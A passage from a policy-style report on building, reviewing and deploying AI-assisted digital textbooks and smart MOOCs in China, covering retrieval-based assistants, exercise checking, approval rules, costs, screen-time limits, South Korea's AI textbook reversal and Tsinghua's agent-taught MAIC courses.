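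Pictures scored lowest, even though the team had trained an image model specifically for teaching diagrams. General image models tended to produce realistic detail when a lesson needed a simple drawing. Newer models may well do better, but even a professional-looking diagram can have a wrong label or proportion. Plain slides were the least engaging component and scored much better with narration, so adding narration is a cheap way for publishers to improve slides they already have.

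Google's system also rewrites the text for a pupil's reading level and interests, so a lesson on Newton's third law can use basketball as its example. In an official Chinese schoolbook, this would replace approved wording with wording that nobody has reviewed. A publisher could instead leave the approved text unchanged and show any rewrite in a separate, labelled panel.

Chen Yonggang warns that too much video and animation can distract students and weaken their ability to reason and imagine for themselves. This is a publisher's judgement, not an experimental result, but it suggests that editors should include a media item only if they can name the idea that pupils would find harder without it.

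### Exercises and answer checks

Four exercises for most ideas would give the chapter about 100 exercises, and another 20 questions could serve as cumulative review. The professional training framework recommends drawing roughly 70% of review questions from the current chapter (14 of the 20), 20% from earlier chapters (four) and 10% from the foundations of the subject (two).

AI can write hundreds of exercises in minutes, but many may not fit the book. One teacher in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) generated twelve questions and found that only three or four matched the textbook. At that rate, an editor would have to read 360 to 480 drafts to get 120 usable exercises. One teacher's result is a very small sample, and a system that works directly from the fixed text should do better. Still, a budget that covers generating the exercises but not checking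 them will be too low.

The same study found that teachers needed both subject knowledge and the textbook to check AI material. One teacher pointed out that AI can present wrong content in a polished structure, and that a teacher without subject knowledge would pass it on. A publisher therefore can't rely on a general proofreader to check AI material.

A good exercise shows why a pupil went wrong. Take this equation:

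(x + 1)/2 − (x − 1)/3 = 1

Multiplying everything by 6 gives 3(x + 1) − 2(x − 1) = 6, and the solution is x = 1. A pupil who forgets to multiply the right-hand side gets x = −4. A pupil who writes −2(x − 1) as −2x − 2 gets x = 5. The software can use −4 as a sign of a mistake in clearing denominators and 5 as a sign of a mistake in removing brackets, and offer different practice for each. AI is useful for predicting such errors, but the editor should work through each one by hand, because a wrong diagnosis would send the pupil to the wrong lesson.

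A digital textbook's answer checker has to compare values, because one that compares characters will reject 3/2 when the stored answer is 1.5. Word problems are harder to check. Suppose three notebooks and a 5-yuan pen cost 20 yuan, and pupils have to write an equation for the price of a notebook, x. The expected answer is 3x + 5 = 20, but 20 − 3x = 5 is just as good. A checker that accepts any equation with the same solution will also accept x = 5 from a pupil who only guessed the price. The developer has to specify which rearrangements count and send doubtful cases to a teacher.

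### An assistant that answers from the book

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may include other textbooks, older editions and mistakes. With retrieval, the software first searches the textbook for the passages most relevant to a pupil's question. It then sends those passages to the model with the question, and instructs the model to answer only from them and cite the page number.

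The search usually works by meaning. A program converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the pupil's question in the same way and compares the two:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for a passage. The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. With two-number lists, a question at (2, 1) and a passage at (3, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, while a passage at (1, −2) scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With this kind of search, a pupil can ask why a number "changes sign when it crosses over" and find the passage on moving terms, even if the book never uses that phrase.

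Retrieval reduces errors because it gives the model the book's own wording. It also makes answers easier to check, and when the publisher corrects a passage, the assistant can use the new version without retraining. But the search can miss the right passage, and the model can misread a passage or add something from its training. Even small failure rates at these two stages add up. For illustration, if the search finds the right passage for 95 questions in 100 and the model then uses it correctly 97% of the time, about 92 of the 100 answers will be both correct and based on the book.

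In mathematics, pupils may also type in equations that aren't in the book. The book contains the method but not the answers, so the assistant has to calculate them. The developer should connect the assistant to a program that solves equations exactly, and have that program check each line of working before the pupil sees it.

The assistant also has to decline questions that the book doesn't cover. A developer can set a minimum similarity between the question and the book's passages, below which the assistant says it found nothing. If the minimum is too high, the assistant will turn away reasonable questions, and if it is too low, it will answer from barely related passages.

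An answer can be correct in general but wrong for pupils whose examination is based on a textbook that gives a different definition. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* describes a vice-principal who restricted teachers' use of ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed textbook.

Chinese publishers have started to build such assistants. In August 2026, People's Daily Online reported in *AI+教育深度融合 学习场景加速创新* on a textbook-learning agent for schools from the technology company Yuanli and the digital arm of the People's Education Press. The partners break the textbooks down into teaching goals, key points, difficult points and resources, and set rules for which data the agent may use. They say general models make factual errors and don't follow the curriculum closely enough. The report gives no error rate for the agent, so a school would have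 to test it before relying on it.

### Testing and updating

The editors test each part as they finish it, but they also need to test the whole chapter on the devices pupils will use. For the assistant, a fixed set of 80 questions would be a reasonable start: 50 that the chapter answers directly, 20 that need a calculation and 10 that it should decline. Teachers should write most of these from questions pupils have asked. AI can produce variations, run the set after each change and flag answers that differ from the last run, but a subject editor has to judge whether a changed answer is wrong.

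Google's rating scheme is useful for other AI-made material. A component scores 1 for accuracy if it is faithful to the source, 0.5 if it has minor inaccuracies, and 0 if it contradicts the source or misses major concepts. Completeness has a separate score. A publisher should not rely on the average, because nine perfect items and one that contradicts the book still average 0.9. Any zero for accuracy should stop a textbook's publication until someone has corrected the item.

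Pupils will find problems that editors miss, such as a simulation that nobody can work out how to start. A small trial can reveal these problems, but it provides much weaker evidence about learning. Google's team compared their system with an ordinary digital reader in a trial with 60 students aged 15 to 18. The group with the AI version scored higher immediately afterwards and in a follow-up test sent out three days later. But the trial covered only one chapter, and the team could not tell which component had helped. All the students with the AI version used the quizzes, so these may account for much of the gain. A companion paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025), found that students also preferred the AI version. Google funded that study and took part in its design and analysis.

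Publishers need to plan and budget for updates before a digital textbook comes out. Chen Yonggang says many invest heavily in making the books and then neglect content updates, technical maintenance and user support. Wu Yonghe and colleagues want teachers to be able to link new research to a textbook, subject to review by the platform. That suits a university course on a fast-moving technology, but in a schoolbook it could leave two classes studying different material for the same exam.

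Publishers can treat the approved text and the additions as separate layers. The text changes only with a new approved edition, while the publisher can repair a video or replace a faulty exercise at any time and record the change. If a new edition alters one definition in the equations chapter, the editor can use the knowledge graph to find the four exercises and three or four links that depend on it. Publishers also need to retest the assistant even when the book stays the same, because the assistant's supplier may replace the underlying language model. They can easily overlook this because their own files haven't changed.

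### University and vocational projects

Six of the 30 AI teaching projects that Shanghai Jiao Tong University approved for 2026 are digital textbooks. Their subjects are electric machines, psychology and behaviour, the history of landscape architecture, culture in French and English vocabulary, Chinese reading for international students, and aerospace. The aerospace team also plans to make a knowledge graph and use the same source material for several purposes. Another six projects use AI for teaching videos. The list records only approvals, so it doesn't show whether any of the books have been finished.

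*AI赋能机床数控技术及应用数字教材知识图谱构建研究* (2026), by Leng Sheng, Chen Weifang and colleagues at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, describes a knowledge graph for a digital textbook on computer-controlled machine tools. *基于知识图谱的《中国茶文化与茶健康》数字教材建设* (2026) describes a textbook on tea culture and health that combines a knowledge graph with online course materials and AI learning modules, and calls it a "third generation" digital textbook.

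Qiu Huaili, Lin Hui and colleagues at Hefei University of Technology based a digital physics textbook on an existing smart course (*基于智慧课程建设数字教材的探索与实践*, 2026). Starting from a course saves money because the videos and exercises already exist. But lecturers leave things out and correct themselves as they go, so the editor has to turn the material into a complete text before software splits and links it.

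The "101 Plan" deals mainly with the quality of the text itself. The ministry started it at the end of 2021 to improve core undergraduate courses. According to Lin Jing (2026) in Zhejiang Daily, its textbook editors include more than 50 members of China's national academies and 80 other leading scholars. In mechanics, Zhejiang University and 15 other universities are working on 12 core courses and six practical projects. Tsinghua University (2026) reports in *Conference on Core Courses Textbook Development for Statistics "101 Plan" Held in Xiamen* that the statistics programme plans 23 textbooks for 13 courses.

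Neither Lin nor Tsinghua says how many of these books are digital, so officials should check before counting them towards the digital textbook pilot. The books do provide a reliable text to start from for digital work. According to the Open University of China's digest, Zhejiang University has already based a smart MOOC with a knowledge graph on a 101 Plan computing course, an introduction to AI.

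Vocational textbooks have to keep up with workplaces as well as with a syllabus. Jiang's cost accounting textbook, at Jiangsu College of Finance and Accounting, is developed with industry. Companies can contribute realistic documents and tasks, which AI could turn into many practice cases with different figures. An editor with accounting experience would have to check that the figures in each case agree and that the procedure follows current rules. A nursing textbook, such as the one by Guo and colleagues, needs to be used alongside supervised practice, because a student can correctly answer every on-screen question about giving an injection and still give one badly.

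### Weak quality and low uptake

Wang Wenliang (2026), at a college in Lanzhou, reports in *教育数字化转型视域下普通高校数字教材建设与应用的现实困境及突破* that digital textbooks in ordinary universities are often poorly matched to the institutions' needs, that acceptance among teachers and students is low, and that institutional support is weak. These problems probably reinforce each other, since teachers who find a book unsuitable won't use it, and the publisher then gets little feedback for improving it.

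Chen Yonggang blames publishers for part of this, saying that some expand blindly and bring out large numbers of titles to claim a share of the market. Training for teachers is inadequate, and incentives for regular use are incomplete. Digital content is also easy to copy illegally, which reduces the income available for updates. Chen works for a publisher, which makes the criticism of the industry somewhat more credible, but the article gives no figures.

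Hu Hao, Wang Tao and colleagues (2026), in *"AI+教材"*, warn that AI can distort the content of medical textbooks and that technology can take over functions that should stay with people. An invented drug dose could do far more harm than a badly chosen mathematics exercise, so medical publishers need specialists to check every generated item. *数字教材建设发展的现实困境与实施路径探析* adds that university teachers' digital skills fall short of what the teaching requires, and that developers can lose sight of a book's educational purpose.

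Most of these are expert judgements rather than measurements. Li Rui's 2026 survey, *AIGC赋能西安市小学数字化教学资源内容开发的现状调查*, provides some data on teachers, though it covers AI-made teaching materials in general rather than textbooks. The 193 primary school teachers surveyed in Xi'an largely favoured such materials but mostly used them superficially. They worried about accuracy and whether the content suited their teaching, and they lacked systematic support.

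If the same is true of digital textbooks, persuading teachers that AI is useful will do little to raise uptake. They need to know who checked the material, and they need time to try it before a lesson. A publisher could help by naming the editor who approved each AI-made item and giving the date of the last check next to it.

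## How a digital textbook is approved, published and brought into class

After its own editors have checked a digital textbook, a state committee must review it and a licensed publisher must publish it before a district or school can choose it from an official catalogue. In December 2019, the ministry set out this procedure for schools in *中小学教材管理办法* and for vocational colleges and universities in parallel measures.

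The drafters had printed books in mind, and each set of measures covers digital textbooks in one sentence near the end. Vocational colleges and universities manage digital textbooks "by reference to" (参照) the rules for print. The school version adds the character 可, so officials "may" apply the rules. It would be risky for a publisher to treat this as a way to avoid review, because resources on the national platform need a content review anyway. Li Linhuo and Shen Pingxia argue that a digital textbook is still a textbook however far technology extends it, so everything its authors compile needs review.

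### How reviewers judge a schoolbook

Before submission, a special unit at the publisher checks the book's political content, mostly with outside experts. If a local organisation wrote the book for the national curriculum, the provincial Party propaganda department also makes an initial check. The publisher must then wait for the ministry to announce a submission period, because reviewers take these books in batches.

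The expert committee of the National Textbook Committee reviews textbooks for the national curriculum, and those with strong ideological content also go to the full committee. Provincial bodies review textbooks for local courses. For politics, Chinese and history, the state itself organises the writing, and every school uses the same book. A commercial publisher with a new digital format therefore has more opportunity in mathematics or science.

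Reviewers judge a book's political direction, accuracy, suitability for the age group, structure and fit with other subjects and school years. A political error is enough to fail it. For a revision, they also check what the authors have added and removed. Reviewers don't know whose work they are reading, except with the state's own books.

A new book goes through two rounds of review. Between the rounds, schools in areas at different levels of development teach from it, and experienced teachers read it. This trial could be especially useful for a digital textbook, because old tablets and slow networks will reveal faults that don't appear in the publisher's office. Reviewers can pass a book, ask for a new submission or reject it. If a book passes, the ministry approves it and lists it in the national catalogue, after which nobody may change the text without permission.

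Publishers need to decide early whether extra material will be part of a textbook. Audio and video that are part of its content count as textbook material and need the same review. Teaching aids don't need that review, but publishers may not bundle them with a schoolbook. In its notice on the 2019 textbook catalogue, the ministry also banned schoolbooks from including web links or QR codes to teaching aids. A publisher with 1,000 extra AI-written exercises can therefore submit them for review as part of the book, or offer them separately without linking to them from the book.

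### Vocational colleges and universities

The further a student is from compulsory schooling, the more the institution decides for itself.

| | Schools | Vocational colleges | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | National experts for national courses, provincial bodies for local ones | National or provincial bodies for books in official plans, appointed experts for most others | The university for books it organises; the publisher or employer for a scholar's own book |
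| Selection | A body that the province designates | The selecting institution's textbook committee | The university |
| Choice of books | Official catalogues | Mainly official catalogues, then a national database | Any reviewed book, with preference for officially planned or prize-winning ones |
| Price | Break-even with a small profit | "Reasonable" | Guidance from the publishing authorities |

The state keeps control of political theory textbooks at every level. In other subjects, a university can review its own digital textbook as long as some of the experts come from outside. It can simplify the procedure for natural science textbooks, and vocational reviewers can do the same for textbooks on practical skills. A university that wants to pilot a digital physics textbook therefore has a much shorter approval process than a school publisher.

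Under its *北京理工大学教材管理办法* (2021), Beijing Institute of Technology has a leading group for textbook work and a separate review committee. The rules cover everything from undergraduate courses to short training courses. According to Sichuan University's *教材征订系统操作指南*, the teacher enters a choice of book in the course system, and the head of the programme, a group in the college and the university's textbook office then approve it in turn.

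### Publication and the national standards

A schoolbook publisher needs a state licence for textbooks and must print exactly what the reviewers approved. Three national standards also apply to the digital version. Xinhua's *China Releases National Standards for Digital Textbooks in Primary, Middle Schools* (2022) reported that they would take effect on 1 November 2022, and a company that sells English translations lists all three as valid. The "T" in their code means they are recommended standards, so a publisher has to follow them only if a contract or a binding rule refers to them.

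*GB/T 41469-2022* covers metadata, the descriptive data that platforms use to find, sort and exchange books. A record for the previous section's chapter on linear equations might give the subject, year group, edition and file format. Zhong Cencen (2022), of the People's Education Press's digital arm, proposed a model for this standard in *中小学数字教材元数据模型构建研究*. *GB/T 41470-2022* sets quality requirements and ways to test them, and *GB/T 41471-2022* covers the basic publishing process.

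*中小学数字教材制作技术规范*, a July 2025 draft industry standard from the China Audio-video and Digital Publishing Association, proposes that publishers tag books according to GB/T 41469 and display text according to GB/T 41470. Video should have a resolution of at least 1280 × 720, and type sizes and line spacing should meet a national standard for protecting children's eyesight. Under the draft, qualified editors check the content and technical editors check the software, item by item. If a book fails on any item, it goes back to the stage where the fault arose.

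Under the draft, AI can help with the first of three editorial reviews. Software can turn speech into text and video into still frames, so the publisher can check them in the same way as the written pages. But the draft covers only text, pictures, sound, video and interactive items that exist before release, not text that a model writes while a pupil is using the book. The national standards probably don't cover such text either, since they came into force in the same month ChatGPT appeared.

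### Text that the AI writes after the review

An AI assistant inside a digital textbook writes a new answer each time a pupil asks a question. The school measures forbid unauthorised changes to an approved book and require authors to resubmit revisions, but they leave open whether an AI answer is part of the book. If it is, the publisher would have to submit every answer for review, which is impossible. If it isn't, pupils could read unreviewed explanations next to approved ones and take both as official.

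Reading every answer is impractical. If 80,000 pupils each ask five questions a day, reviewers would have 400,000 answers to read. A reviewer who reads one answer a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so the job would take more than 800 reviewers.

Before publication, reviewers can still check the fixed text, the passages the assistant may search and the developer's instructions to the model. They can also approve a pattern for exercises instead of each exercise. For example, there are 8 × 20 × 10 = 1,600 equations of the form ax + b = c with a from 2 to 9, b from 1 to 20 and a whole-number solution from 1 to 10, and a program can check them all in advance. A publisher can also generate hints and explanations beforehand, submit them with the book and switch off live text generation.

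Reviewers have to rely on samples to check free conversation. If they test n randomly chosen questions and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. After a test of 300 answers with no serious error, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 4,000 bad answers a day in this example. After 3,000 such answers, it could still be as high as 0.1%, or 400 a day. These limits hold only if the test questions resemble what pupils ask and the model stays the same.

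The ministry's 2022 rules for content on the national platform and the platforms connected to it, *国家智慧教育平台数字教育资源内容审核规范（试行）*, cover digital textbooks. They require both machines and people to review resources before upload and at every update. A new language model would reasonably count as an update. Reviewers must also keep out content that makes pupils' thinking lazy, so an assistant that only gives pupils homework answers could fail review even if every answer is correct.

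Li and Shen propose a national management platform for digital textbooks, with traceable content and AI that helps monitor the books in use. The platform would help officials find which version of a book produced a wrong answer and how many pupils saw it. But an AI monitor can miss the same mistakes as the AI it monitors, so people would still need to read a sample of answers and act on complaints.

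None of this is settled policy. In its list of research topics for 2026, the ministry asks for a management model that suits textbooks in the age of AI, and for AI tools that assess textbook quality. It also proposes pilot digital textbooks for courses about AI, so the pilots may start there. In *政策工具视角下我国数字教材政策的演进逻辑与创新路径*, Jin Mulan, Zhong Shaochun, Huang Menghan and colleagues (2026) coded 32 ministry policy texts on digital textbooks from 2001 to 2024. They found that policies on compiling content concentrate on overall design and on review and revision. An AI assistant that keeps writing after the textbook is approved doesn't fit that pattern well.

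Until the ministry decides, it is safest to keep the assistant separate from the approved text, like the other additions, with a label, a log of its answers and a switch that turns it off without closing the book. In schools, the assistant might then count as a teaching aid, which the publisher could not bundle with the book or link to from its pages, and this is a good reason to offer it through the national platform. University and vocational publishers have more freedom to add links, but they must withdraw a textbook if linked content causes serious harm. A regulator could easily apply the same rule to an assistant.

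### Selection, hosting and devices

Each province decides who selects its schoolbooks. Under Beijing's *北京市中小学教材选用实施细则*, the district education department normally selects them, though districts can let strong senior high schools choose their own. A committee makes the decision, and nobody who publishes or distributes textbooks may sit on it. The education department publishes the result on its website, and the province reports all selections to the ministry within 30 working days.

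Changing to a different edition is slow. The selecting body has to consult teachers, pupils and parents and get the province's consent, and the new edition normally starts with the youngest year group. A three-year junior high school would therefore need three years to switch completely. A digital version with the same text as the current book would probably not count as a change of edition, which gives publishers a reason to keep the text unchanged.

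The platform then hosts the book. The ministry's 2022 rules make both the platform's operator and whoever puts material on it responsible for the content. The industry draft adds that publishers should check the display on every type of device and give each release a version number. They should store the published copy separately from the one editors are working on, so that a half-finished correction can't appear in a lesson.

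Some digital material already reaches schools this way. When the ministry issued its 2024 catalogue for compulsory education, it made listening materials for foreign-language textbooks and digital demonstrations for physical education free on the national platform. Schools still need devices to play them on. Clause 12 of the April 2026 plan promotes "smart terminal devices" but doesn't say who should buy them.

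### Copyright, price and who pays

Suppliers to the national platform must verify their identity and sign an agreement on the use of their material. Ownership must be clear, and the material must not infringe anyone's copyright, image rights or privacy. The publisher of a digital textbook therefore has to check old contracts. Permission to print a poem does not necessarily cover a narrated version, a copy on 300,000 tablets or an assistant that paraphrases the poem for a ten-year-old. The publisher should settle the rights for all these uses before the review, because replacing a poem afterwards means changing an approved text.

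Schoolbook prices must follow the principle of 保本微利, or breaking even with a small profit. This is easy to apply to printed books, whose costs end on delivery, but a digital textbook's AI assistant costs money every time a pupil uses it. For example, if a digital textbook costs 3 million yuan to develop and 300,000 pupils each use it for a year, development costs 10 yuan per pupil. If each question to the assistant costs 0.01 yuan, a pupil who asks 500 questions adds 5 yuan, and one who asks 2,000 adds 20 yuan, twice the development cost. The measures give no method for including these running costs in the price.

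Public money pays for textbooks in compulsory education, which covers primary and junior high school. In Shanghai, district budgets cover them at both state and private schools, and schools may not charge pupils, according to the city's autumn catalogue notice (Shanghai Municipal Education Commission, 2019). For core subjects, schools may order only one book per pupil. Under a rule like this, a digital textbook has to replace the paper one, be free, or be funded from another source. University students usually buy their own books and may be unwilling to pay for access that ends with the course.

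### Screen time in a 40-minute lesson

The government also limits how long pupils can use a digital textbook in class. Under its 2018 plan to prevent short-sightedness, teaching with electronic devices should in principle take up no more than 30% of total teaching time. The ministry and two health agencies repeated the limit for primary schools in November 2024, according to China Daily's *Ministry issues guideline on children's eye health* (2024). In a 2025 notice on eyesight checks, the ministry again told local authorities to carry out the 2018 plan. The limit therefore almost certainly still stands in December 2026, although the latest official *近视防治指南* (2026), a medical guide to short-sightedness, doesn't mention it.

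Thirty per cent of a 40-minute lesson is 12 minutes. A teacher could spend three minutes on a simulation and eight on exercises, leaving one for logging in. The class would have to use paper, discussion or the blackboard for the other 28 minutes, so a digital textbook can't simply replace a printed one in every lesson.

The limit applies to total teaching time, so it need not be 12 minutes in each lesson. A day of six such lessons allows 72 minutes. If a school used tablets for one whole lesson, it would have 32 minutes left for the other five, or just over six minutes each. Subjects therefore have to share the screen time, and someone in the school has to keep count. The wording also doesn't make clear whether use of a teacher's projector counts. A digital textbook that records minutes of use for each class would at least let the school track time on tablets.

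Moving an exercise to paper doesn't remove all the strain on the eyes. The 2026 medical guide treats all prolonged close work as a risk and recommends a break of 10 to 20 minutes after every 30 to 40 minutes. But officials have a strong reason to keep the limit. China Daily put the rate of short-sightedness among children and adolescents at 52.7%. The consultation draft of the 2018 plan set a target of below 38% for primary pupils by 2030, which is also the deadline for the AI plan's goals.

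### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea went much further and faster. Its education ministry announced a programme of personalised learning with AI in February 2023, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence in Public Schools*. By late 2024 it had certified 76 AI textbooks, as The Korea Herald's *AI textbook in classrooms* reported, and it planned to make them compulsory for selected year groups from March 2025. In January 2025, after protests from teachers, parents and politicians, the ministry made their use voluntary for the first year. The books still came out in March, for English, mathematics and computing.

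President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had championed the project, then lost office in April after trying to impose martial law. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, had campaigned against the policy, and in August lawmakers took away the books' textbook status, Scroll.in reported. The books became "teaching materials". Schools may still use them but no longer get government support for doing so.

South Korean adoption figures vary with the date and the schools included. Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide* reported that 2,027 of 11,785 schools (17.2%) had completed the adoption process by mid-February 2025. The Sun Malaysia's *30% of South Korean elementary schools using AI textbooks* gave 29.1% for elementary schools and lower rates for middle and high schools. Scroll.in gave 37% for the first semester. More schools may have joined by then, or the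 count may have differed. Adoption fell after the change of status, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reported a forecast that it might drop to 2–3%.

According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*, 98% of schools in conservative Daegu used an AI textbook in at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong. Pupils' needs can hardly differ that much between the two cities, so local politics probably influenced adoption more than the quality of the books did.

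The programme cost over 1.2 trillion won (about £650 million) in public money, and publishers invested another 800 billion won, according to Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*. The campaign group lists software faults, factual errors, pupils who couldn't concentrate on the screen and extra work for teachers. These are complaints rather than measured effects on learning. Even so, certification had clearly not removed every error. Support for teachers was also limited, since the government planned to train 1,200 digital tutors for 6,000 schools, or one for every five.

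Schools can still use the AI textbooks if they can pay for them. Nothing suggests that lawmakers have since restored the textbooks' old status, so this is probably still the case in late 2026. There seem to be no published figures on how many schools use them now.

Several of these problems could recur in China, since software faults, factual errors and extra work for teachers don't depend on the political system. Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* reported that schools lost financial support for subscriptions when the law changed. A Chinese digital textbook that dropped out of the official catalogue would probably also lose its claim on the free-textbook budget, leaving its publisher with the development costs. *South Korea reverses AI textbook policy after public and legal pushback* partly attributes the reversal to the policy being based on regulation instead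 of legislation. China's pilot is based on a ministerial notice, which the ministry could replace with another.

An election or an opposition majority in parliament could not reverse the policy in China. A rushed national launch is also less likely, because the April plan provides only for pilots and new schoolbooks need a classroom trial before final approval. But while South Korea's teachers and parents could force a retreat within months, Chinese teachers who dislike a digital textbook are more likely to open it only when an inspector is watching and otherwise use paper. The ministry would then need to check how long classes use the book, because the number of schools that have adopted it would be a poor measure of use.

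## How to build a smart MOOC

A MOOC does not go through the state review that a schoolbook needs, so a university can release one much faster than a publisher can release a digital textbook. Courses on the national platform still need a content check. A course team's main decision is how much of the teaching to give to AI. It can add AI tools to an existing course or build a course that AI agents teach.

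### What the older MOOC lacked

In an ordinary MOOC, everyone gets the same videos in the same order, and the quizzes return a score. A learner who gets lost can replay the video, or post a question on a forum and wait for a reply. *Massive Open Online Courses (MOOC)* (Kady and Vadeboncoeur, 2024) lists high dropout, reliance on learners' own motivation and uneven access to technology among the format's problems. Critics also point out that participants tend to come from developed regions and already be well educated.

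AI can shorten the wait for an answer and may help with motivation, but it doesn't help a learner with a poor connection. Learners can often download a video in advance, while a live conversation with an agent needs a connection throughout.

### A definition and five forms

One definition of the smart MOOC comes from Xu Xiaofei, a computer scientist at Harbin Institute of Technology. In Frontiers of Digital Education's *Call for Papers*, Xu and John Impagliazzo of Hofstra University describe an open online course that upgrades the traditional MOOC with AI, big data and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). Its purpose is "mass customized learning", which means teaching thousands of people while adjusting to each of them. They expect several forms:

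| Form | What it adds | Does it respond to the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| DMOOC | A digital presenter | Not by itself |
| IMOOC | Intelligent, interactive functions | Yes |
| AMOOC | AI agents | Yes |
| VMOOC | Virtual reality | To actions in the virtual scene |
| OMC (open metaverse course) | A shared virtual world | Depends on the design |

The last column is an interpretation, because Xu and Impagliazzo describe each form in only a few words. Their definition also sets no minimum, so a university could replace a filmed lecturer with a computer-generated one that reads the same script and call the result a smart MOOC. A better test of whether the plan's aim has been met would be whether the course answers, adapts or converses.

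The terms are still changing. Xu Xiaofei and Su Xiaohong (2024), in *从MOOC到IMOOC再到OMC*, used IMOOC for an "intelligent interactive virtual MOOC" and expected it to develop into the OMC. By 2026 virtual reality had become a separate form. The special issue that Xu and Impagliazzo are editing on these concepts is due on 31 March 2027. A contract signed before then should list the functions it requires rather than rely on an abbreviation.

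One early smart MOOC comes from Xu's own institute. In *人工智能赋能的智慧课程和专业建设*, a presentation for the education company Chaoxing, Qin Botao (2026) calls Harbin's "Introduction to Computational Thinking" China's first intelligent interactive MOOC. The course has digital doubles of its teachers, virtual teaching scenes, support for several languages and an AI assistant that answers questions immediately. The ministry chose it as a typical case of AI in higher education.

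Qin also presents a smart MOOC on integrated circuits from Fudan University in Shanghai. The software tests learners, builds a profile of each one, assembles a personal path through the material and tracks progress towards goals. Learners can practise in simulated settings with an AI companion. Chaoxing sells teaching software, so the presentation is better evidence of what such courses contain than of how well they work.

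The journal *Computer Education* published a three-page "Smart MOOC Action Declaration" (智慧慕课行动宣言) in its first issue of 2026, according to the reference list in the Open University of China's digest. Its signatories and commitments do not seem to be publicly available outside the journal, so officials should get the text before they cite it as an obligation. They should also not confuse it with the Action Declaration of China MOOCs, which predates ChatGPT by more than three years. The ministry issued that declaration in April 2019, according to the Asian Association of Open Universities' *Open and Distance Education In Asia*.

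### Upgrading an existing course

The course platform Zhihuishu upgraded Zhejiang University's "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence" by rebuilding it around a knowledge graph, and the Open University's digest presents it as a benchmark for smart MOOCs. *数字化课程建设技术标准*, a technical standard from Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in Wuhan (2026), allows a team to make this kind of upgrade by building a smart course from the videos, slides and exercises of an older one.

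The team first collects the syllabus, videos, textbook, slides and exercises, then uses them to build the graph by hand, from a spreadsheet or with AI. Every point in the graph must link to teaching material, and a teacher must confirm the points, links and labels. In an introduction to AI, one point might be gradient descent, a method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. A link to a whole lecture would meet the standard, but a link to minutes four to nine would be more useful to a learner.

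The developer then adds the assistant, which can search the course material the way a textbook assistant searches a book. If the developer also gives it timestamped subtitles, it can send the learner to the moment in the video where the lecturer explains the point.

Adaptive exercises need a way to judge what each learner knows. One common method keeps an estimate, for every idea, of the probability that the learner has mastered it. Suppose the estimate for gradient descent starts at 50%. Learners who have mastered the idea answer correctly 90% of the time, and the others guess the right option out of four 25% of the time. After one correct answer, the new estimate is:

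(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.78

A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.93, and the software can move on. A wrong first answer lowers it to 0.12. The software can then follow the graph back to derivatives, which gradient descent depends on, and test those. The developer chooses the 90% and 25% figures and should check them against real answers. If many strong learners fail the same question, the question is probably flawed.

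The old videos may also need to be split. Zhongnan recommends clips of 5 to 20 minutes, so a 45-minute recording would become at least three clips. A digital presenter may not copy anyone's face without permission, and the university has to approve and register the presenter. Teachers must review any text that AI helped to write, and the course has to disclose its use of AI.

Smart MOOCs are especially suitable for subjects in which a computer can check the work. *Innovation of Teaching and Learning Scenes and Models Empowered by Artificial Intelligence* (Su, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes Harbin's experience with AI in programming courses, where software can run a student's program as well as comment on it.

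According to Qin, a more advanced smart course would draw on several courses in the same field. A learner in an AI course who is weak on derivatives could then get a clip from a mathematics course, and the AI course's team would not have to film its own. This requires the courses to describe their material in compatible ways and their owners to agree to share it.

### A course taught by agents

Tsinghua University's MAIC (Massive AI-empowered Course) gives AI a much larger part of the teaching. In *From MOOC to MAIC* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues propose an online classroom in which each learner studies with a group of AI agents. According to *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2026), over 500 student volunteers took part in the first trials, which covered two Tsinghua courses, one on AI and one on learning skills.

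Teachers and teaching assistants still prepare the course, working with agents to design the slides and lecture scripts, as *Student-AI Interaction in an LLM-Empowered Learning Environment* (2025) explains. Each slide is a unit of interaction, so the learner discusses one small piece of the lecture at a time.

Six agents take part in the class. The AI teacher lectures, answers questions and prompts deeper thinking, while the AI teaching assistant keeps order. The others include a Questioner, a Note Taker and a Sparker, which contributes creative ideas. Before an agent writes anything, the software gives it the current material, the learner's messages, the earlier conversation and a description of its role.

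Director agents monitor the class and adjust which other agents take part, according to *Student Development Agent* (2025). In Tsinghua University's example, the system might give more turns to simulated classmates that ask probing questions when the moment suits more demanding thinking.

A learner alone with a chatbot has to think of every question. Simulated classmates can raise points that the learner has missed, and several agents can answer the same question from different angles. But this gives the learner more text to read and the teachers more to check.

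Adding AI agents doesn't remove the old MOOC's main weakness, which is dropout. *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025) treats dropout as a continuing problem in MAIC and sets out a process for predicting which students will leave and intervening.

### From a document to a live class in OpenMAIC

In March 2026 the Tsinghua team released OpenMAIC, a successor that anyone can install. The project's guide, THU-MAIC's *OpenMAIC*, describes version 1.5.0, dated 24 November. The software can make a lesson from a topic alone, or from documents, slides, spreadsheets, pictures and recordings. It first writes an outline, then turns each item into a scene.

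For example, a teacher might upload a set of slides and a textbook chapter for a lesson on overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The software extracts the content, and the university can connect a separate program to handle difficult tables and formulas. An AI model might then propose an outline with eight slides, a simulation, two quizzes and a project.

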